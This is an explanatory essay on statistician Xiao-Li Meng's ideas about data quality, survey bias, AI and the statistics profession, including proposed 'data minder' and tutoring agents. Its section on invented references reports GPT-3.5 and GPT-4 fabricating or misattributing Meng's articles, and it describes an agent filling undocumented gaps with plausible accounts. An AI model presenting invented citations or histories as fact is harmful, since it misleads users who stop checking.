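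Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in India, without Meng, in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. The Facebook survey had about 25,000 responses a week, an average error of 37 points and an effective sample size of 2. A probability survey with 2,700 telephone interviews had an effective sample size of only 9, so careful sampling doesn't guarantee a good result when many people fail to respond. Yang and colleagues also found that the effective sample size rose when they estimated changes over time or differences between women and men, because a bias that affects both sides of a comparison equally cancels out.

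According to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, most German surveys in the first months of the vaccination campaign underestimated the vaccination rate, while later ones mostly overestimated it. Meng suggested for the 2020 election that *ρ* could be measured once and used to correct later surveys, but in Germany a correction based on the early surveys would have made the later ones worse.

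### Invented references

A chatbot's answer is not an average of recorded values, so the formula can't be used to calculate its error. Meng tested ChatGPT much more simply, by asking it for representative articles he had written. In March 2023, GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version, listed four articles, all of them invented. Meng reported in his column that he repeated the request on August 20 with GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. GPT-3.5 listed five articles and invented only the last, a 1990 paper with Alan Gelfand, with whom Meng had never written anything. GPT-4 listed six articles, four of them with incorrect authors. In two cases it replaced a real coauthor with another of Meng's colleagues.

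GPT-4's most instructive mistake was crediting Meng and his doctoral adviser, Donald Rubin, with an article comparing software packages that Nicholas Horton and Stuart Lipsitz had written. Meng pointed out that "software" appeared in only one of Rubin's many titles and in none of his own. He thought that a program trained on patterns in text has trouble learning from what is missing, which is plausible. Someone with both men's publication lists could see the absence at once, but a model answering from its parameters has no list to check and relies on associations it learned between titles and names.

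In his correction, Meng dates Horton and Lipsitz's article to 2012, but the volume he cites came out in 2001. People, like chatbots, get references wrong from memory, and the remedy for both is to look them up. Many chatbots can now search before they answer, so the 2023 tests of two programs are not a guide to current ones.

Meng's larger worry was that invented facts would end up in the training data of later models. Training on model-written text can also make rare material disappear, a separate problem that researchers call model collapse and that needs a different remedy. Suppose that one page in 1,000 mentions some fact, and that a model trained on those pages writes 1,000 new ones in which the fact is just as rare. There is a 37% chance that none of the new pages mentions it. If that happens and the next model learns only from the new pages, the fact is permanently lost. Keeping the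 original pages in the training data prevents this loss.

Meng was describing the other danger, in which false material builds up. Keeping the original pages slows this but does not stop it. Suppose that each model repeats the false references it learned and invents new ones at a rate of 1%. If every model trains only on the previous model's output, about 10% of references are false after ten rounds. If developers instead keep everything, and each round adds as many pages as there were at the start, the share is about 2% after ten rounds and keeps rising slowly. Only checking removes the false references. Developers who train models on model-written proofs or code can have a computer check them. A catalog can show whether a cited article exists, but it is harder to check whether the article supports the claim.

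Meng's questions about who collected the data and what has happened to the data since also apply to training text. A page a model wrote can look just like one a person wrote, so telling them apart reliably requires a record of where each page came from.

### The data minder

In 2026, Meng proposed having an AI agent ask the questions. *LAMBDA* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a system that lets people analyze data by typing requests in ordinary language. Lin's *Discussion of LAMBDA* explains that one agent writes the code, and an "inspector" agent looks at errors that occur when the code runs and proposes corrections. Meng welcomed the inspector but observed that it mainly serves the modeling stage; code can run without errors even when the data list deaths by the wrong date.

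He therefore suggested adding a "data minder". Before the analysis, this agent would take users through the four questions, warn them of likely problems, point them to relevant literature and help them write a data confession. In the heat-wave case, it could draw on the large literature on reporting delays and remind the user to ask the city what its daily count meant. Meng had thought of the problem only because he had once studied delays in reporting AIDS cases. A language model is well suited to raising such questions because it has learned from far more specialties than any one statistician knows, and the user can quickly dismiss an unnecessary question.

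The agent's answers are riskier than its questions. Meng cautions that it can point to literature "at least when it does not hallucinate". A false assurance that Montreal lists deaths by the day they occurred would be worse than no answer, because the user would stop looking. Similarly, if the user doesn't know how someone cleaned the data, the agent may fill the gap in the confession with a plausible account, producing the nicely packaged garbage that Meng warned about. A safer design would let the agent ask questions freely but require it to cite a document or a named person for every answer, and print "unknown" where there is neither.

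An agent can't recover a dataset's history if nobody recorded it. Meng acknowledged in 2021 that data minding would be "severely limited" without documentation. Zhu (2026), in *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?*, cites Meng's proposal and accepts that sometimes nobody available knows the answer. The analyst can then make a narrower claim or leave the matter open. Zhu has built a related agent, a consultant for questions of cause and effect. He also recommends that agents ask about the world the user knows. For example, a doctor may not know whether the observations in a dataset are independent, but can say whether the same patient appears twice. Zhu describes how the consultant works but doesn't evaluate whether it improves analysis.

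In *Rejoinder to the Discussions on "LAMBDA"*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) promised Meng and the other commentators concrete plans to address their suggestions. A trial of a data minder should compare it with a printed copy of the four questions, because the questions alone may provide most of the benefit.

The vaccine surveys suggest a difficulty for such a trial. A user asked about the Facebook survey could have answered that it reached only Facebook users and that its organizers advised caution about overall levels, which would have been enough warning. The answers for the Household Pulse survey would have sounded much better, because the Census Bureau ran it, drew households at random from its own address file, and adjusted the results for education and race. But response rates were only about 6–8% in early 2021. The bureau published those rates, but none of the four questions is directly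 about them, so a user could have described the careful sampling and left out the best reason to doubt an estimate that was 14 points too high.

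## Teaching statistics and the profession's part in AI

Publishing a survey's response rate does little good if nobody who uses the data knows to worry about it. Meng would like a statistician to be there to raise the concern, and in his spring 2025 HDSR editorial he discussed whether there will be one. Others could carry on statistics even if the profession faded. In his column, Meng warned his colleagues not to repeat the fate of operations research, the mathematical study of how best to run supply chains, airline schedules and the like.

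Operations research is a less gloomy precedent than it sounds, because a field can evidently lose standing and still employ many people. In the mid-2020s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 100,000 operations research analysts, at least three times as many as statisticians. This was decades after Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of the field, complained in *The Future of Operational Research Is Past* (1979) that his colleagues had retreated into mathematics and lost touch with managers' problems. Something similar may be happening in statistics. Meng told Chen that fifteen years ago almost all his students would have become professors, whereas most now go into industry. If they do statistical work there under other job titles, a count of statisticians will miss them. His column, however, is more about influence than about jobs.

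The worry is common among the profession's leaders. In *Statistics at the Crossroads*, his address as president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Cai (2025) described a field at "a pivotal moment". He adapted the text for print with help from ChatGPT.

### Three styles of statistics

Meng found a remedy in the work of the historian of science Christopher Phillips who, writing in HDSR, had distinguished three styles of statistical reasoning, "modeling and fitting", "statistics as decision-making" and "statistics as consensus". A drug trial can illustrate all three. Modeling and fitting means estimating how much the drug lowers blood pressure and how uncertain that estimate is. Decision-making means weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of withholding a good one. Consensus means getting the company, the doctors and the regulator to agree beforehand which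 outcome will count, so that they will accept a result they dislike.

Meng thinks statisticians are comfortable with the first style and should keep it while doing far more of the other two. He admits that this is uncomfortable, because leaders have to choose between "getting it right" and "getting it going" and make judgments that the data alone can't justify, and they may have to compromise on principle to reach agreement.

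Modeling takes judgment too. Meng's example is Jeffrey Rosenthal's HDSR article on whether a very long winning streak in online chess means that a player cheated. If a strong player wins each game with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of winning the next 45 games is below 1%, but over 10,000 games the player can expect about nine streaks at least that long. With a winning probability of 0.85, the expected number drops to one. Any judgment about cheating therefore depends heavily on an estimate of skill, for which there is no hard theory. Rosenthal concluded that an unexpected streak is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of cheating, and Meng praised his caution. But the website still has to decide whether to ban the player, and a statistician who only reports the probability leaves that decision to someone who may understand it less well.

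Meng used the column to recommend two other HDSR articles on the profession's future. Kirch, Lahiri and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Statistics in the Era of Data Science*, reported on a 2023 workshop in Germany. They wanted a common language for data science, but also asked what formal modeling, inference and the mathematical perspective still add, a question Meng passes over quickly when he discusses styles. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics and AI*, recounted a March 2024 webinar on how to attract students and money, change what journals publish and modernize teaching. The statistician David Donoho suggested there that statisticians "wear AI t-shirts" to show they were willing to take part. Meng co-wrote the article, so it isn't independent support for his view.

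### Co-leaders and quality controllers

Meng told Chen that statisticians belong at the core of data science but should not be its only leaders. He pictured a center with two directors, one a statistician and the other a computer scientist. His reason was that statisticians would probably never have come up with large language models, and could not have built or popularized them on the same scale.

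Below the directors, he wants companies to put statisticians and computer scientists on the same team, with the statisticians acting as quality controllers from the beginning. The US Census Bureau once asked him to do this job when it wanted a statistician to judge whether the work of economists building models was legitimate. He also wants statisticians to help build the counter-tools he proposed as a defense against faulty AI systems.

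Meng doesn't explain what happens when the two directors disagree, or what a quality controller can do about a fault the rest of the team would rather ignore. To check a language model, a statistician would need access to the training data or a good sample of it, the results of internal tests, records of how the model behaves in use, and enough computing time to repeat doubtful experiments. The statistician would also need some power to delay a release. Meng doesn't mention any such rights. His closest proposal is for new institutions in which universities and companies would be equal partners, since universities lack the data, the computers and the people, but he said he didn't know what form these institutions would take.

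The pharmaceutical industry, where Chen works, suggests how statisticians get authority. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug works, so a company that ignores its statisticians risks failing to get its drug approved. Chen warned that methods won't survive on tradition or regulatory mandates alone. She may be right, but the mandate is a large part of why drug companies listen to statisticians, and software companies faced no comparable requirement.

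Large drug trials also have committees from outside the company that review the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Meng's single team lacks that independence, because the quality controller shares the builders' deadlines and perhaps their bonuses. An AI project could use both a statistician on the team, who can improve the design early, and an outside statistician whose objections the team can't overrule.

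Another route is through university administration and data collection. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a town hall that statisticians held in 2024. The biostatistician Bhramar Mukherjee said there that a post in research strategy at the University of Michigan had given her direct access to the provost and the president, and had involved her in investments far larger than people in a single department usually imagine. She urged statisticians to run large data collections themselves, as a biostatistician did when Michigan started its biobank. Statisticians who run a collection know who designed it and how. But statisticians will need to change how departments hire and promote. Abel Rodriguez said at the same meeting that academic hiring strongly favors new methods, so it is no surprise that students avoid work on data.

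### An example with split data

Meng's most concrete case for statistical thinking concerns datasets that are too big to process at once. Analysts often split the data into parts, run the same analysis on each part, and average the results. Meng told Chen that this can go badly wrong in regression, and that analysts should first add up the quantities used to calculate the regression estimates across all the parts, then calculate the estimates from the totals.

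A line through the origin, *y* = *bx*, illustrates his point. The least-squares estimate of the slope is Σ*xy*/Σ*x*². Suppose part A of a dataset has Σ*xy* = 2 and Σ*x*² = 1, and part B has 99 for both. The slopes are 2 and 1, and their average is 1.5. Adding the sums across the two parts before dividing gives 101/100, or 1.01, which is the slope for the whole dataset. The plain average weights both parts equally, although part B holds 99% of the information about the slope. The two sums contain everything needed to compute the estimate, an instance of what statisticians call sufficiency.

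Meng called the averaged estimate "highly biased", which is wrong for a correctly specified linear model. If *y* equals *βx* plus random errors that average zero at every *x*, each part's slope is right on average, and so is the mean of the two. The loss is in precision. With errors of variance σ², the pooled slope has a variance of σ²/100, while the average of the two slopes has a variance of

(σ² + σ²/99)/4,

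or about σ²/4. That is 25 times as large, so the typical error is five times as large. Even this loss comes from the lopsided split. With two random halves of a large dataset, Σ*x*² would usually be nearly equal in both, and averaging would cost almost nothing.

His warning does apply to estimates that are biased in small samples. A common estimate of variance divides the sum of squared deviations by *n*, so on average it is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance. With 1,000 observations, that is 99.9%. If the observations are split into 100 parts of ten, the estimate from each part is 90% of the true variance on average, and so is the mean of the 100 estimates.

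Meng added that machine learning researchers go to great lengths to prove how to combine estimates when sufficiency already provides the answer. Sufficiency does provide the answer for linear regression, but in logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, no short list of sums is enough to compute the estimate, so theorems about combining estimates are still useful. Engineers who train language models already follow a version of his advice by spreading each batch of text over many processors and combining the processors' calculations of how to adjust the parameters before adjusting them.

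### Thought against brute force

Meng thinks the cost of AI will bring statisticians more work. In early 2025 he gave Chen the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had shocked the stock market by performing so well with apparently few resources. He wasn't surprised, because he attributed its success to "doing better with thought" where richer companies had relied on brute force.

In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model was carefully designed to use only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but it also relied on brute force, learning from 14.8 trillion tokens. Many of the savings came from computer engineering, such as less precise arithmetic and faster ways to move data between chips, and few came from methods taught in statistics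 departments.

Studies of AI progress support Meng only in part. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a company that trains its model a year after a rival needs about a third as much computing, so DeepSeek needed less partly because it trained later. Ho and colleagues also attributed 60–95% of the performance gains to more computing and the rest to better algorithms.

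Even that division may be too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, gains a larger advantage over an older design as the amount of computing grows. The best ideas may therefore most benefit the companies with the most chips. A company that halves the cost of training can also spend the savings on a larger model, and competition encourages it to. Statisticians could help find such savings, but brute force might remain just as important.

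Eric Xing, a computer scientist, drew nearly the opposite lesson from language models at the town hall that Donoho and colleagues recorded. The models' developers made few assumptions about the data, used little linguistic theory, and put speed ahead of mathematical rigor, yet the models worked. Xing told statisticians to stop treating proofs as the main source of trust. He argued that if he pours a glass of water safely 100 times, nobody needs the equations of fluid dynamics.

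Statisticians have a good answer to that. A person who spills 3% of the time will still get through 100 pours without a spill about one time in 20, so the record doesn't rule out a 3% failure rate. That rate hardly matters for water, but it would for an AI system that people use a million times a day. The 100 pours also don't show how well the person would pour on a moving train. Xing is right that this answer doesn't need a theory of how water flows, but it does need a theory of evidence. Donoho nevertheless called practically every point Xing made "solid gold" and said statisticians were in denial. He was gloomier than his remark about t-shirts suggests, and said departments can't simply add "data science" to their names.

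### What to teach, and what to drop

The summer 2023 reading group at Harvard was an early attempt to teach generative AI. According to the schedule Meng printed, it spent the first four weeks on how the technology works, what products existed and how to write prompts. Later sessions covered its use for code, text, graphics and literature searches, and one covered its pitfalls. Only the last two sessions, on interpreting models and calibrating their uncertainty, were on research topics. Pairs of students, or a student and a professor, led most of the sessions, which is sensible when the professors are beginners too. None of the session titles mentioned the data behind the models, which is odd for a group of statisticians.

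Meng is blunter about the permanent curriculum. He told Chen that he had been urging his department not to spend an entire semester on linear regression, because other material would prepare students better for real problems. Xing made the same complaint about year-long regression courses and wanted departments to decide what to remove before deciding what to add. But Meng's split-data example is about linear regression, and students need to know regression fairly well to see why adding the sums works and why the average isn't biased. A shorter course could still teach that much and drop many of the special cases.

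Other speakers whom Donoho and colleagues recorded proposed more additions to the curriculum than cuts. Mukherjee wanted every student to take at least an introductory course in deep learning, and Rodriguez wanted them to learn version control and basic software engineering. Dan Nettleton defended experimental design and mixed-effects models, which scientists still need for the experiments they run every day. He didn't expect doctoral students to get more time, so he proposed a smaller common core and more variety beyond it. He compared the profession to a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees and works well only if the trees differ. Of these proposals, his fits most easily with Meng's teams, in which nobody has to know everything.

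AI now does much of the routine work, so Taback (2026), in *Generative AI Spotlights the Human Core of Data Science*, would build courses around formulating problems, designing measurements, reasoning about causes, checking methods, taking responsibility and explaining results to the people who will use them. Students would question a model's output and prompt it again instead of accepting the first answer. But beginners can't judge the output. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that a calculator is wrong if it gives 29 for 12 × 17, but students who haven't learned what to look for can miss a misleading regression.

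Taback calls these skills "irreducibly human", which goes further than his argument supports. No dataset comes with the question its user ought to ask, so something has to supply it, but that doesn't prove that only a person can. He also cites a test in which ChatGPT's data analysis tool produced mediocre results, which can't establish a permanent limit. A safer reason to teach the skills is that people who lack them can't tell whether an AI system has done the work well.

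### Agents that teach by asking

In his comment on LAMBDA, Meng suggested that AI could help teach such judgment. His "mindware agents" would question people as they analyze data, so that they gradually get better at it. The name comes from "mindware", David Perkins's word for the rules, knowledge and strategies people use to reason. Meng calls the method "reverse prompting" because the agent prompts the user.

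The questions would come partly from a checklist Meng had published in 2022. It includes questions about which approximations are most vulnerable, whether the user has verified the calculations by a different method, and whether there is any cherry-picking and why it should be harmless. Meng first wrote them as "Did I" questions, but changed them to "Do you" after Thomas Junk objected that the past tense meant asking them too late.

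Meng also printed nine strategies that ChatGPT-5 had suggested, and not all of them serve his purpose. If the agent chooses a suitable test by default, the analysis may improve, but the user learns little. Telling users that others with similar data often tried a certain method could teach them to follow the crowd. Asking users about assumptions, and reminding them less often as they improve, is closer to what he wants.

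Several of these strategies are nudges, small changes in how people meet a choice that leave them free to choose. Meng cited a review by Mertens and colleagues (2022), *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, as evidence that nudges have "consistent, measurable effects" of small to medium size. The average effect across more than 400 results was about 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers are more likely to publish a study when the nudge worked, and Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias in their data. Meng doesn't mention a reply from the same year, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, in which Maier and colleagues corrected for the bias and got an average of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14.

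Some nudges can work even when the average effect is near zero. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examined 126 trials by two American "nudge units". The researchers had all the units' results, so failed trials couldn't be left out. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the units wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in published academic studies. A gain of 1.4 points can be worthwhile for a letter that costs almost nothing, but it is weak support for Meng's claim that a nudging agent would be a "robust mechanism" for improving how people reason with data. Most of the trials also measured what people did next, not what they had learned.

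In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand Turkish high school students through mathematics practice sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students with only their usual materials. Those with a tutoring version, which gave teacher-prepared hints and held back the answers, scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those who had never had one, so holding back answers avoided the harm but produced no clear gain. The practice scores alone would have greatly overstated how much either chatbot helped students learn.

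*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a better result from Harvard. Physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active class, according to tests taken right after the lessons. So a mindware agent might work, but to show that it does, users would have to do better analyses on a new dataset with the agent switched off, not just while it is running.

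Few developers have tried anything like this. Zhu reviewed 60 AI systems for data analysis and found that, as of October 2026, only seven had documented interactions designed to examine assumptions, check methods or prevent misleading analysis. Other systems may have undocumented features of this kind, and users may ignore the documented ones.

Zhu proposes that statisticians build the systems. For example, a person might ask an agent whether they sleep longer on days when they walk more, and the pattern might depend on a few days with hardly any steps. The agent should then ask whether the person was inactive on those days or had taken off the watch that counts the steps. A statistician can specify when the agent should ask and what each answer should change, and leave much of the programming to a coding agent.

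This weakens one of Meng's reasons for co-leadership, that statisticians often lack experience in building large systems, but it doesn't make them independent. As Zhu points out, the platform such an agent runs on controls part of how it loads its instructions, what it keeps when a long conversation is shortened, and what it has permission to do. The quality of its reasoning also depends on the underlying language model, so a statistician would have to retest the questions whenever the model's owner replaced it.
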